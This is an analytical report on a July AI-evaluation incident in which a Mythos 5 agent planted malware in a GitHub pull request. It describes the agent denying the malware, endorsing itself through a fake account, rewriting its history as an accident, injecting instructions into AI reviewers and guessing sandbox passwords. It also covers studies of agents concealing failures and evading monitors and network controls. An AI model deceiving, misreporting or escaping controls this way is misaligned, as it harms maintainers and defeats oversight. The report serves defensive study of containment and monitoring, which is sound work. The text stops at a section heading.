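Demir's experience fits the example fairly well. He had found what he thought was malware, but two accounts contradicted him and he began to doubt himself. His doubt would have been sensible if both accounts had belonged to real people who had read the code. He settled the matter by running the code in his own sandbox and using Claude, an assistant from the same family of models as the agent, to help evaluate it. This gave him evidence that didn't depend on what either account said.

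### Imitating an accused person

On a simpler reading, the agent was imitating how accused people write. Language models learn from human text, which includes many accusations. Often the accused person denies everything, a friend vouches for them, and when the evidence becomes awkward, the accused says it was all an accident. The text also includes many discussions of fake reviews and the mistakes that expose them. The agent could have produced all its replies by continuing such a scene, without keeping track of what Demir or the maintainer believed.

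This accounts well for the denial, the thanks and the excuse. It also fits the agent's persistence, which Anthropic's replays of the July transcript suggest had little to do with anything Demir wrote. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in just 5% even when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that the developers were real. An agent that hardly ever stops will also carry on after a warning, whether or not it has thought about who has read the warning.

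The timing of the second post is harder to explain this way, because the agent applied the idea to its own two comments and gave the reader's likely conclusion as its reason. But even that may require only a general rule, such as "comments posted together look coordinated", which someone can follow without knowing anything about the particular people reading. Most plausibly, the agent had a workable general idea of what makes readers suspicious and used it deliberately in this thread. It is much less clear whether it also kept track of what each person had found out.

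Imitation and social modelling can overlap, since people also learn to lie from examples. If a model has learned enough from stories about deception to choose a suitable lie for a new situation, the lie is just as effective whether or not we call it imitation. It is more useful to ask how well the behaviour adapts when the situation differs from the usual story.

Researchers could test whether the agent tracked Demir's suspicions by restarting the July run at his warning, keeping the code the same and varying what he claims to have found. He could express only vague unease, quote the line that fetches the malware, or flag a harmless line by mistake. An agent following a stock script should give roughly the same denial each time, while an agent that tracks his beliefs should offer an explanation for the quoted line. If he flagged the harmless line, the second agent could answer truthfully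 about it and not mention the malicious one.

The replays by AISI and Anthropic varied what the agent knew about its targets, mainly whether the targets were real. To test whether the agent tracked others' suspicions, researchers would instead have to vary what the targets knew about the agent. They would also need many repetitions, because the delay appears in only one transcript and Anthropic had not seen this kind of social engineering of real people in any earlier incident or internal evaluation.

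### When the supposed reader changes

Anthropic's study of the PyPI incident comes closest to such an experiment. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often when Anthropic described its question as a private note, although nothing about the package or the internet had changed. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with humans.

The result is evidence of sensitivity to an audience, which is one part of modelling suspicion. It doesn't show much more than that, because the experiment changed who would supposedly read the answer without specifying what that reader already suspected. Anthropic also describes the effect as not large, and found that the wording of its questions generally influenced the answers. For example, "What's going on?" often produced a different response from a pointed question about the internet. Some of the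 increase may therefore come from the extra words in the private version.

In one of the exchanges where Mythos 5 withdrew an admission of possible harm, the questioner came closer to accusing it. The model had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. The questioner then reminded it that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding. The model dismissed its earlier estimate as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

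No new information about the target had come up between the two answers, but the questioner had noticed a contradiction. This passes the literal test, and the revised figure was convenient for an agent that wanted to continue. Yet the model may simply have been making its answers consistent, as it might in any conversation. To tell these explanations apart, a questioner could point out the same contradiction in a friendly way and in a suspicious way, and compare how much the figure changes.

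In a case from another developer, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face held back the flags they had worked out because they expected a scorer to disqualify them. That scorer apparently did not exist. This is strong evidence that agents can plan around an expected judgement, but it does not show that they can follow one person's growing doubts through a conversation.

Some of the other July runs show planning of this simpler kind. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight of them and that, in five of those, Mythos 5 anticipated an AI review of its code and tried to embed instructions to steer the reviewer. The agent was preparing for an observer before anyone had become suspicious. It may have thought of the reviewer as a mechanism with a known weakness, so these runs add little evidence that it modelled others' suspicions.

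### Internal signs of concealment

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. They search for features, patterns of internal activity that tend to appear when the model processes a particular concept. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that features linked to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during some episodes of misbehaviour by early versions of the model.

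Anthropic also had the model's internal activity translated into plain language, as it later did for the PyPI run. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of this part of the system card, quotes one translation that describes the model as preparing to "cheat while maintaining plausible deniability". Deniability depends on what other people can prove, so the phrase closely matches the behaviour in question.

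If these readings are right, the early versions represented the idea of escaping suspicion while they acted, and weren't just producing innocent-sounding words by habit. But a feature like this would presumably also activate when a model writes a detective story or summarises a fraud trial, so its activity shows that the model is dealing with the concept, but not whether it is estimating what a particular observer thinks. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers showed that the feature becomes more active as an observer grows more doubtful, and that suppressing it changes the model's answers.

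The plain-language descriptions need even more caution. In the PyPI study, Anthropic applied the same kind of tool to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them, about 4%, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes a benign explanation, that the model was writing out an argument that everything was simulated and the descriptions may only repeat that argument. The phrase about plausible deniability could have a similar explanation.

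Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the early versions of Mythos Preview were trying to complete their users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals, and it did not observe the severe behaviour in the final version. A model without hidden goals could still track suspicion, just as a student who copies an essay only to have something to hand in still has to think about what the teacher will notice. The bigger limitation is that these readings come from early versions of a different model, so they make it more plausible that something similar happened in Mythos 5 in July but do not show that it did.

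### Denials and hidden failures in other tests

Denials are common in less dramatic settings. In an AISI study of cheating, all five models cheated on their tasks, and most denied it when asked. A question about cheating suggests that somebody suspects it, so the models that denied it at least failed to be honest under mild suspicion.

The denials are weak evidence that the models tracked the suspicion, because a model can say no to every such question without considering what the questioner knows. A model may also not think it cheated, particularly if nobody had expressly forbidden the shortcut it found. The evidence would be stronger if the questioners had sometimes mentioned proof and sometimes only a hunch. Models that confessed mainly when faced with proof would be adjusting their answers to what the questioner could show.

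Agents also conceal failures before anyone has asked. In the 2025 study *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Dadi Guo and colleagues tested 11 language models on 200 tasks in settings where something was wrong, such as a broken tool or an information source that did not match the request. The agents typically guessed a result, substituted another source or made up a file without telling the user. Instructions meant to prevent this had only a limited effect.

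The name comes from the way employees sometimes deceive their superiors to protect their image. The comparison may suggest that the agents think more about their superiors than the behaviour requires. An agent with a strong habit of delivering work that looks finished would behave the same way, and the user in these tasks had no suspicion for it to track. This is the weakest evidence here that agents model suspicion. It is still worrying for anyone who relies on an agent's report of its own work, because when nobody is asking questions, an agent can mislead its user by leaving out the failure.

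## How an agent can make its earlier activity look harmless

Leaving out a failure works only until somebody notices the failure. By the time the July agent had to defend itself, Demir had found the malware, and the code and the agent's descriptions of it were on a public page. The agent then edited the page.

### What the agent changed in July

AISI reports that after the public challenge, the agent "edited its earlier activity to appear harmless". According to Gooding, it edited its earlier posts, rewrote the history of its code, and presented the malware as something left in by accident during development. The first two changes altered what a newcomer to the page would find, while the third offered an explanation to people who already knew about the malicious code.

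According to The Record, the agent rewrote the code history to remove evidence. The replacement code was also malicious, so the rewrite continued the attack. A contributor who only wanted to escape blame could have closed the pull request and left. The July agent was still trying to get the maintainer to merge its code, so it needed the pull request page to look as if someone had caught and fixed a mistake.

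Saying that the code was left over from testing was a good way to make the earlier activity look harmless. Programmers do forget to remove test code, and a reader cannot verify this by looking at the current version, because the claim is about what the author was thinking hours earlier.

None of it worked in July, because Demir had already run the code, and the maintainer examined the request and found the dropper. The edits might have worked better on a maintainer who arrived late and had nobody to warn them.

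### Why an edit can pass for tidying

A contributor can edit much of what a reviewer reads on a pull request. Code-hosting sites allow this so that people can fix typos and remove passwords they pasted in by accident. Many maintainers also ask contributors to combine a dozen messy commits into one clean commit before merging. A rewritten history is therefore not suspicious in itself, and may even make a contributor look considerate.

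Readers also tend to see only the latest version. GitHub marks edited comments and lists replaced commits, but a maintainer with 20 pull requests to review usually won't check the earlier versions.

Git, which keeps the history of projects on GitHub, makes it possible to detect a rewrite. It gives each commit a fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the files, the message, the author's name, the date and the previous commit's fingerprint. If a contributor alters one commit, its fingerprint and those of all later commits change. Anyone who kept the old fingerprint can detect the change, but someone who has only the new version can't, because the rewritten chain is just as consistent as the original. The fingerprint also doesn't prove that the name or date is accurate, since both come from the contributor's own computer.

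Honest authors can avoid the problem simply by listing their changes. Anthropic did this in an update on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, which has a list at the front of the corrections the company made three days later. One correction clarifies that testers had tried to defeat one key component of the company's monitoring system, not the full system. Later readers can see from the list that the text has changed. They still have to trust the author to list every change, but an omission would at least create a specific false impression that someone with the old version could expose.

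### Who can alter which record

An investigator who suspects an agent of editing its past should first ask who could have changed each piece of evidence.

| Record | Who can alter it | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The contributor's posts, description and proposed commits | The contributor | What the contributor now wants readers to see |
| The agent's notes and summaries of its own work | The agent | What the agent will take for granted when it resumes |
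| The code-hosting site's event log | The site's operator | Which account did what, and when |
| Copies held by other people | Whoever holds each copy | What an earlier version contained |
| Transcripts and logs outside the agent's reach | The organisation that stores them | What the agent did and wrote, in order |

Readers can easily mistake text that an agent wrote for a record that the site itself made. The July agent wrote a false approval notice that looked automatic. The site records a real approval as an event, so a coding assistant or a person could have exposed the notice by checking the request's status.

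An agent's notes can mislead the agent that wrote them, as the word "personas" may have done in the July run. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. In 2% of its answers, it claimed that the maintainer was simulated and cited as evidence an issue or pull request that it had opened itself. This can happen even if the agent never meant to deceive anyone, but investigators should still treat such notes as the agent's account of events, which may be wrong.

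#### Event logs and other people's copies

A site's event log is much harder for a contributor to change, but it records which account acted, and several agents can use the same account. In another July run, a Mythos 5 agent publicly exposed the credentials to its GitHub account, and agents in separate runs found them and took over the account. Gooding reports that the agent's malicious code needed the credentials to communicate through GitHub, while iTnews reports that the agent leaked them deliberately so that others could use them. Either way, an entry under that account's name doesn't show which agent was responsible.

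Copies held by other people are useful because the author can't alter them. GitHub emails new comments to people who follow the project, and later edits don't change those emails. Anyone who has downloaded the proposed code also keeps that version. How someone made a copy determines what it can prove. A screenshot of the July agent's bug report on myPhotos would have missed the instructions for coding assistants, which the displayed page did not show.

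AISI and GitHub protected other users by cleaning up the site, but as a result, outsiders who want to check the story probably now depend mostly on saved copies and AISI's transcripts.

#### Logs that the agent cannot reach

Those transcripts are the main reason anyone knows about the plan behind the edits, and editing a comment on GitHub doesn't change them. Gooding counted 212,840 messages in the 122 runs. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed at the time.

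Logs have to be kept somewhere the agent cannot write to, and the agent's own machine may not be such a place. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the eight other runs that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. There is no indication that it wanted to alter logs, but an agent that gains control of a machine may be able to change anything stored on it.

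An unaltered transcript can also be incomplete. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, tools that read the model's internal activity indicated that it suspected a test, though its written reasoning didn't mention this.

In July, a smaller model that was summarising some of Mythos 5's reasoning appeared at one point to refuse to go on. According to The Record, it wrote that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, account compromise or evading security measures, and then resumed the summary. AISI took this as evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal is reasonable evidence that the reasoning read like a plan to deceive. However, investigators who read a summary depend on the smaller model, which may leave things out.

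The Record adds that Anthropic's own research found that written reasoning is often inaccurate, while later work by METR suggests it may still be highly informative. These findings are compatible, just as an investigator can learn a lot from an accountant's false invoices, especially by comparing them with bank records.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns companies that an agent under investigation may have created, changed and interpreted the logs, messages and code histories that investigators examine. Investigators ordinarily treat these records as by-products of the conduct in question, and test them for gaps and signs of alteration. If a company asks its agent to explain an incident, the report may be clear and well organised even though the agent has the most reason to hide what happened.

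### One pull request and three readers

An invented example shows what difference the records make. At 09:00, an agent using an ordinary-looking account opens a pull request on a small calendar program. The description reads "Fixes wrong dates and adjusts the installer." The first of its two commits fixes the dates, and the second adds a line to the installer that downloads a program from elsewhere and runs it.

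At 10:15, a volunteer tester comments that the installer change downloads an outside program and that nobody should merge it. Five minutes later the agent replies, "Nothing here downloads anything." At 10:40 it replaces both commits with one that contains only the date fix and shortens the description to "Fixes wrong dates."

By the time the maintainer first opens the page at 16:00, the agent has removed the malicious installer line, and only a small, correct change is visible. The tester's warning was accurate when it was posted, and the agent's denial was false. Now the warning describes a line that isn't there, and the denial is true of all the code on display. Unless the maintainer looks at the list of replaced commits, the tester seems careless and the agent seems patient. The good reputation this gives the agent might help with its next request.

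The tester read the page early and knows what was there, but without a saved copy can offer only memory as evidence against the visible code. If the tester did download the original version and posts the line at 16:30, the agent replies that the line was left over from its own testing and that it removed the line as soon as it noticed.

The maintainer can now be sure that the line existed. The excuse is harder to judge, because an honest contributor who had forgotten a line of test code might have left almost the same record. The site's event log shows that the agent replaced the commits 25 minutes after the warning, but an embarrassed beginner might also have denied the problem, checked the code, found the line and quietly removed it.

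An investigator with the agent's transcript can also see what the agent intended. At 08:30, the agent wrote that a download in the installer would give it access to users' machines, and then wrote the line for that purpose. At 10:25, it wrote that it should remove the line before the maintainer arrived.

| Question | Late reader, current page only | Early reader with a saved copy | Investigator with independent logs |
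|---|---|---|---|
| Did the request ever contain the download? | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| When did the line disappear? | Unknown | After the tester saved the copy | 10:40, 25 minutes after the warning |
| Was it left over from testing? | The question doesn't arise | Possibly | No, the agent added it to gain access |

Most maintainers will never have the transcript of a stranger's agent. They can still save the code as soon as they suspect something, and judge a contributor by the original version as well as the corrected one. They should also review any replacement from the beginning. The replacement commit in the example was clean, but the one in July contained new malware, which a maintainer would have missed by checking only that the reported line was gone.

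### Other agents that hid their traces

In one case, an early version of Mythos Preview made a change and took steps to keep it out of the version history. This is a more thorough kind of concealment than replacing commits on GitHub, where the site's event log still shows that a replacement took place. If a change never enters the history, a reviewer has no entry to look up and would have to compare the files directly or read the agent's transcript.

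Transformer reports that Mythos Preview also covered its tracks while describing this as tidying. The behaviour was extremely rare. A readout of the model's internal activity described the same step as cleaning up to avoid detection. The readout doesn't prove a motive, but it points to the weakness that the July agent later exploited, which is that users often want an agent to clean up and rarely question it.

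In the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's agents tried to clear their traces to fool a scorer that apparently did not exist. People investigating a break-in may need those same traces, so an agent that alters them to pass a test can also mislead investigators, even if it never considered that anyone would investigate.

The agents did not manage to hide what happened. OpenAI's technical report covers events as early as May, when agents were already using the shared package store to communicate in unexpected ways. More than a thousand agents were exchanging messages, so clearing one agent's traces would still have left many other records of the events.

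Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also describe simulations in which agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The mislabelling adds to the July case because a false label leaves every word of the transcript intact, so a check for alterations would find nothing. Anyone who sorts thousands of transcripts by label would still be misled.

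*I Must Delete the Evidence* (2026) reports a simulated study of 16 models, many of which suppressed evidence of fraud and violence. The number of models suggests that the behaviour is not specific to one company's training. The study is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would do this at work, where the circumstances might be less dramatic and the agent might have other ways to respond.

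### Whether anyone asked for the concealment

These cases differ in how far someone had invited the agent to hide things. The invitation can be direct, as when an operator tells an agent to delete a file, or it can come from the agent's assigned role. If a developer tells an agent to protect its employer's interests, and the agent then finds evidence of the employer's crimes, it may treat suppressing that evidence as part of the job. This would still be a serious fault, because a decent employee would refuse, but the fault would be excessive obedience, and it would be little evidence of whether the agent hides its own mistakes.

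The Mythos Preview cases are the clearest examples of an agent choosing to conceal its activity, because users have no obvious reason to want a change kept out of the version history. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also chose to clear their traces, although they had a motive because they expected to be disqualified.

The July run is harder to classify. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but its task was hacking, and human attackers routinely hide what they have done, so the agent might have seen concealment as part of the role. However, the exercise rewarded finding the flag and gave no credit for going unnoticed. Anthropic also found no concealment by the same model in the PyPI run, where it had much the same role but nobody had accused it of anything. In the July run, the agent made its edits in response to a warning that could have lost it the maintainer's approval.

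To test whether an agent conceals evidence because of its role or by its own choice, researchers could give it the same task several times, changing one detail at a time. The damaging record could concern the agent's own error or its employer's, and the agent's role could call for loyalty or for neutral record-keeping. If the concealment stopped when the loyal role was removed, developers could reduce it by writing better instructions. An agent that still deleted evidence of its own errors as a neutral record-keeper would need different training, and its operators would need to keep the logs somewhere else in the meantime.

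## What network controls can and cannot stop

The July agent could post denials and rewrite its code history only because its machine could connect to GitHub. Without internet access, it could not have found myNetwork or written to the maintainer. This is the simplest argument for network controls, and it is strong because it holds regardless of what the agent believed about its targets or how it was trained.

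The first of the three lessons in AISI's incident report is to control internet access more tightly, followed by live monitoring and better test design. Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented its own four incidents. According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), some observers thought AISI should have seen the need for tighter control beforehand and criticised it for allowing open internet access, particularly after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

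### What the Tor alert achieved

Network monitoring also led AISI to the attack, although nobody at the institute was looking for a deceptive agent. The security team noticed the Tor traffic, which Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* calls weird because the agents already had legitimate internet access.

GitHub deserves part of the credit, because the agent had turned to Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and a control at another organisation could detect that. A barrier can be useful even if an intruder gets past it, because the way they do so may be easy to notice.

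But the alert covered only the route, not the messages. It would have looked much the same if the agent had used Tor to upload a harmless file. Someone still had to read the agent's activity to learn that it was trying to deceive a maintainer.

The alert also led directly to only one of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, and AISI found the other nine by going through transcripts. One in ten is not a fair detection rate, because AISI ended all the runs before any of them could set off a later alarm. By then, though, several agents had already acted out of bounds on the open internet.

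### Two comments that look the same to the network

Suppose a pull request on GitHub adds a single line of code, which downloads malware. An agent with permission to use GitHub is about to comment on the pull request. It could write "The new line is unsafe", which is true, or "The new line is benign", which is false.

| Feature | True comment | False comment |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The new line is unsafe | The new line is benign |
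| Destination | GitHub | GitHub |
| Protocol | Encrypted web traffic | Encrypted web traffic |
| Volume | 22 characters | 22 characters |
| Time | 14:05 | 14:05 |
| Verdict | Allowed | Allowed |

A rule that depends only on destination, protocol, volume and timing must treat these two comments alike, because they match on all four. If it blocks the lie, it also blocks the warning. The same is true of any other rule or machine-learning system that uses only those features.

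Giving the rule a memory only adds to the features it uses. If it also considers the machine's last thousand connections, it still treats two comments the same way when they follow the same thousand connections and their other features match. A rule that picks messages at random for closer inspection is equally likely to pick either comment.

This limit applies only to messages that match. False messages may often travel with unusual traffic, and a rule can then catch many of them. According to Risky Bulletin, the July agent probably used Tor for its fake accounts. If so, the traffic that carried some of its lies did stand out. But a rule that flags Tor would also flag a sincere endorsement from a programmer who uses Tor for privacy, and it would miss a false comment sent over an ordinary connection.

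### Five controls applied to the July attack

A network control that cannot detect lies can still block the messages that contain them. The table compares five controls, assuming that each works as intended and that the list of permitted sites includes GitHub.

| July action | No access | Permitted sites | Read-only access | Anomaly detection | Content inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pull request | Blocks | Allows | Blocks | Probably misses | Might flag the code |
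| Denial and false endorsement | Blocks | Allows | Blocks | Probably misses | Might flag the use of two accounts |
| Emails to developers | Blocks | Blocks, unless an email service is on the list | Blocks | Might flag | Might flag malicious downloads |
| File transfers | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Might flag | Might flag malicious files |
| Hidden instructions in a bug report | Blocks | Allows | Blocks | Probably misses | Might flag the instructions |
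| Tor connections | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Flagged | Can't read them, but can refuse them |

Only the Tor entry under anomaly detection records something that happened. The others are inferences from how the controls work.

#### No internet access

Isolation would have blocked everything in the table, but AISI left the internet open so that the agents could download tools. Testers can install tools in advance, but then the agent has only the tools they thought of, so the results may understate what a criminal could do with the same model.

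Isolation doesn't depend on judging what an agent writes, so it is the most dependable of the five controls when it works. It failed in the Hugging Face incident and in Anthropic's four incidents. OpenAI has also disclosed that its models reached the public internet during supposedly isolated exercises run by Irregular. CyberScoop dates that incident to 29 July, the day after AISI's alert.

Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal tests and found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. The company concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

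Testers also have to isolate agents from one another. CyberScoop reports that in AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to recover accounts with GitHub tokens that another agent had left behind. These tokens let a program act on behalf of an account. Cutting off the internet would have closed this channel, but agents can also communicate through a store shared by many sandboxes, as the OpenAI agents did when they built a message board in one.

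#### A list of permitted sites

A list of permitted sites that included GitHub would have kept the agent from using Tor or the file-transfer service, and probably from sending the emails. If the list left out email providers, the agent might also have had trouble opening GitHub accounts, since the lack of an email address had already held up the same model in the PyPI run. But once it had an account, it would have made its pull request, denial and endorsement on GitHub, which the list permitted.

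Removing GitHub from the list would have stopped those too, but the agents would have lost access to a lot of software. Testers could copy selected projects to a local server, though they would again have to guess which tools an agent will need.

A list of sites controls where an agent goes but not what it does there. This matters most for large sites that serve many purposes. On GitHub, the July agents could download a tool, write to a stranger, leave notes for other agents and run code in GitHub's own containers. A rule that names only the site has to allow all of these actions or block them all.

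#### Read-only access

A proxy that decrypts traffic can let an agent fetch pages and files but block anything it tries to submit. This seems like a good tradeoff for a test like AISI's. The agents could have downloaded most of their tools, but could not have opened an account, posted a comment, sent an email or left messages for one another.

Blocking an agent from sending data would also hinder work that requires it. A coding agent could not report a bug, and many online services return nothing until users log in or submit a query. Testers would have to make exceptions for these services and decide what the agent may send to each one.

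Under a read-only rule, the agent could still have found myNetwork and mistaken it for part of the exercise. Reading can also do harm. An agent that finds a leaked password may be able to copy private data without posting anything, because the rule does not check whether the agent is entitled to read what it fetches.

#### Anomaly detection

In *AI Security Incident Case*, the security company NSFOCUS proposes five signs that defenders could look for in a case like the July one. Three concern traffic: connections to Tor and similar services, unusual requests to platforms such as GitHub, and several account registrations from one source. The run in which an agent created 145 repositories might well have matched the second sign.

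These alarms depend on knowing what normal traffic looks like, but an agent on a hacking exercise may legitimately send large numbers of requests at three in the morning, and several registrations from one source could come from a programming class. A strict setting would interrupt a lot of harmless work, while a lenient one would let a single false comment through.

NSFOCUS's other two signs can't be detected from network traffic alone. Someone has to read a pull request to find hidden instructions in it, and a defender has to know how a maintainer normally communicates to notice an email that doesn't fit. Even that knowledge would have helped little with the July emails, because the agent wrote under invented personas that had no history to compare.

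Anomaly detection also often raises the alarm only after the traffic has left, as it did in July.

#### Content inspection

A proxy that reads outgoing content could have searched for malware in the agent's files and proposed code. It might have done better than a human reader at finding the hidden instructions in the myPhotos bug report.

During a hacking exercise, agents download attack tools and write malicious code because the testers have asked them to. A filter that blocked all such material would end the test almost at once.

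A more workable rule would check both content and destination, allowing attack code to reach the simulated network but not a public site. This would have stopped the July pull request if the inspector had recognised the dropper. It would also prevent an agent from sending maintainers a demonstration of a genuine flaw it had found in their project. The rule would not have stopped the agent's comments, which contained no attack code, only claims about the code and the commenter's identity.

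### From reading a message to judging it

A proxy that decrypts traffic can distinguish "The new line is unsafe" from "The new line is benign", which rules based only on destination, protocol, volume and timing cannot do. But suppose two contributors each post "The new line is benign", one about a line that corrects a date and the other about a line that installs malware. An inspector that reads only comments must give both the same verdict. It has to examine the code to tell them apart.

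The July agent made three claims, each of which needed different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the request downloads or runs anything | What the code does | Anyone able to read or run it |
| The second account is an independent reviewer | Who controls the two accounts | AISI, and possibly GitHub |
| The malicious code was left over from testing | What the agent intended when it wrote the code | Investigators with its transcript |

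Software can often check the first claim by running the code in a sandbox and recording what it tries to download. An attempted download that contradicts the claim refutes it, but finding none is weaker evidence because the code may behave differently on another machine.

The agent's operator was better placed than the maintainer to check the second claim. A decrypting proxy at AISI could have recorded one test machine using two GitHub accounts, one of which thanked the other for its independent review. The agent's delay between posts might have misled a reader on GitHub, but not someone with that log. If the agent had used Tor for one of the accounts, the proxy could not have read that traffic and would have had to refuse the connection.

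Limiting each machine to one account would cause little trouble on a test range, but it would be a nuisance in an office, where colleagues sometimes share a machine and many programmers keep separate accounts for work and private projects. The log would show that a machine had used two accounts, but someone would still have to find out whether they belonged to the same person.

The third claim is about what the agent was thinking hours earlier. It had written the code as part of an attack, and the evidence for this was in its transcript. An inspector that could use that evidence would effectively be a monitor of the agent's actions and reasoning, not a network control. Developers typically use such monitors alongside network monitoring, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

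An inspector on the network can hold a message back before anyone receives it, but the traffic alone doesn't give it a reason to do so.

### AISI's changes since July

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in a post on building a more secure test environment that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluation work. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber security, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. AISI calls this the first phase and says more work remains.

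AISI's cyber tests therefore no longer include open internet access by default, as Anthropic confirmed later that month. The institute had said in August that it was building fine-grained controls into its cyber ranges and hoped to keep the tests as realistic as they need to be. Staff can still make a case for internet access, so some future agents may get it. How well the new controls protect those agents' potential targets will depend largely on whether the agents can write to the sites they visit.

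AISI also wrote that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The replays by Järviniemi and colleagues support this advice, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite instructions in its notes not to, whereas a correctly configured firewall would have refused a forbidden connection every time.

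The Australian guidance also covers the case where containment fails. It recommends using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. Both would limit how long an escaped agent could do damage.

Anthropic had been hardening its systems since April, partly by blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but it admits that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. When a partner's test of an unreleased model needs the internet, the company now works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

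According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will assess outside testers' requests to enable internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of common standards for internet access in pre-release tests. A shared standard would help because several developers use the same testing firms, so one firm's mistake can expose the public to more than one company's models.

### Agents whose job is to write to people

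The new rules are mostly for tests. *Securing AI testing environments* explicitly excludes production environments, where agents do real work, and Anthropic's requirements for testers don't apply to customers who use its models with the usual safeguards. This boundary is sensible because an agent that attacks simulated machines doesn't need to contact strangers, so isolation can protect the public without limiting the test much.

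An agent that answers customers' emails or contributes to open-source software could not do its job under the same rule. Its operator has to let it write to people and can use network controls only to limit which people. For example, a company that assigns an agent to one open-source project could use a proxy that lets it post only there. That restriction would have protected myNetwork in July, because AISI had not assigned any agent to that project.

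The maintainer of the assigned project would get much less protection. The agent could send that maintainer a malicious pull request, deny that it was malicious and then blame an accident, all over a connection the company had approved. Limiting the agent to one account would prevent the false endorsement, but not the rest. Blocking the agent's posts would stop the lies, but also the bug fixes the company wanted from it.

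These controls also depend on the person who runs the agent to apply them. A maintainer cannot make a stranger isolate an agent, and a criminal using one to plant malware has no reason to do so. The maintainer's own firewall cannot replace these controls, because it records only an ordinary connection to GitHub.

However, maintainers can test a stranger's code on a machine with no internet connection. If Demir's container had been offline, the July agent probably could not have taken control of it, although he might have learned less about what the code did. An offline test protects the tester's machine, but the maintainer still has to decide whether to merge the code, which depends partly on whether they believe the person who sent it.

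## What human reviewers and automated monitors caught and missed

In July, the maintainer of myNetwork had to decide whether to accept a request after one stranger called the code malware and two accounts, both belonging to the agent, called it safe. Following the majority would have meant wrongly accepting the request, but the maintainer rejected it because of what the code contained.

### How the attack failed

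Demir came across the pull request by chance while looking for open-source projects to work on. According to Reuters (2026), he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and wanted employers to be able to see his code. He posted that the request contained "a hidden malware dropper", which anyone could check by examining the code.

The replies explained in detail why he was wrong, and the second account was presented as Lena Brandt, an engineer based in Germany. The replies made him doubt himself until he tested the code in an isolated container.

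He assumed he was dealing with a human hacker because the other side "was clearly lying to me". The mistake made no difference, since a dropper is just as dangerous whoever submits it. This helps maintainers, who often can't tell whether an account belongs to a person or an agent.

Less is known about how the maintainer decided, because Reuters could not reach them for comment. It is unclear whether they would have found the dropper without Demir's warning.

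### Why the margin was narrow

AISI called the margin narrow because the outcome depended on people noticing the attack. Several ordinary circumstances could have changed that outcome.

The whole run lasted less than a day and a half, so a maintainer who approved fixes quickly might have merged the code before Demir saw it. Quick tests would not have helped much. Gooding reports that the agent's malicious code included one version designed not to run during a project's automatic checks and another that made the installation appear successful. A maintainer who saw the checks pass, or who installed the update and found that it worked, could have been falsely reassured.

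Many small projects have only one person to approve changes. Demir was in effect a second reviewer, but nobody had appointed him, and he could easily have chosen another project that week.

The apparent agreement between the two accounts was also dangerous. It unsettled even Demir, who had already found the malicious code. A maintainer who had not yet read the code would have had less reason to doubt it, and might have blamed the warning on an overexcited beginner.

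Vigilance may not explain every failed attempt. Gooding reports that AISI could not establish whether the developers opened the agent's emailed file transfers. If they didn't, the cause could have been suspicion, a spam filter or time away from email.

### What monitors would have done

Nobody was watching the agent's actions as it took them. On 23 July, two days before the unsanctioned activity began, AISI had published early lessons from its attempts to defeat AI companies' internal monitors, but its own cyber test had no monitor that could block individual actions. AISI has since introduced live monitoring, which should be able to block them.

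The best evidence of what monitors can do in cases like this comes from Anthropic, which tested several monitors on transcripts of three of its own incidents, but not on the AISI run.

| Monitor | Mythos 5, PyPI package | Opus 4.7, real company | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked | Would have blocked | Would have blocked |
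| Auto-mode classifier | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor that reads reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions, probably a miss | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |

#### Live monitors and classifiers

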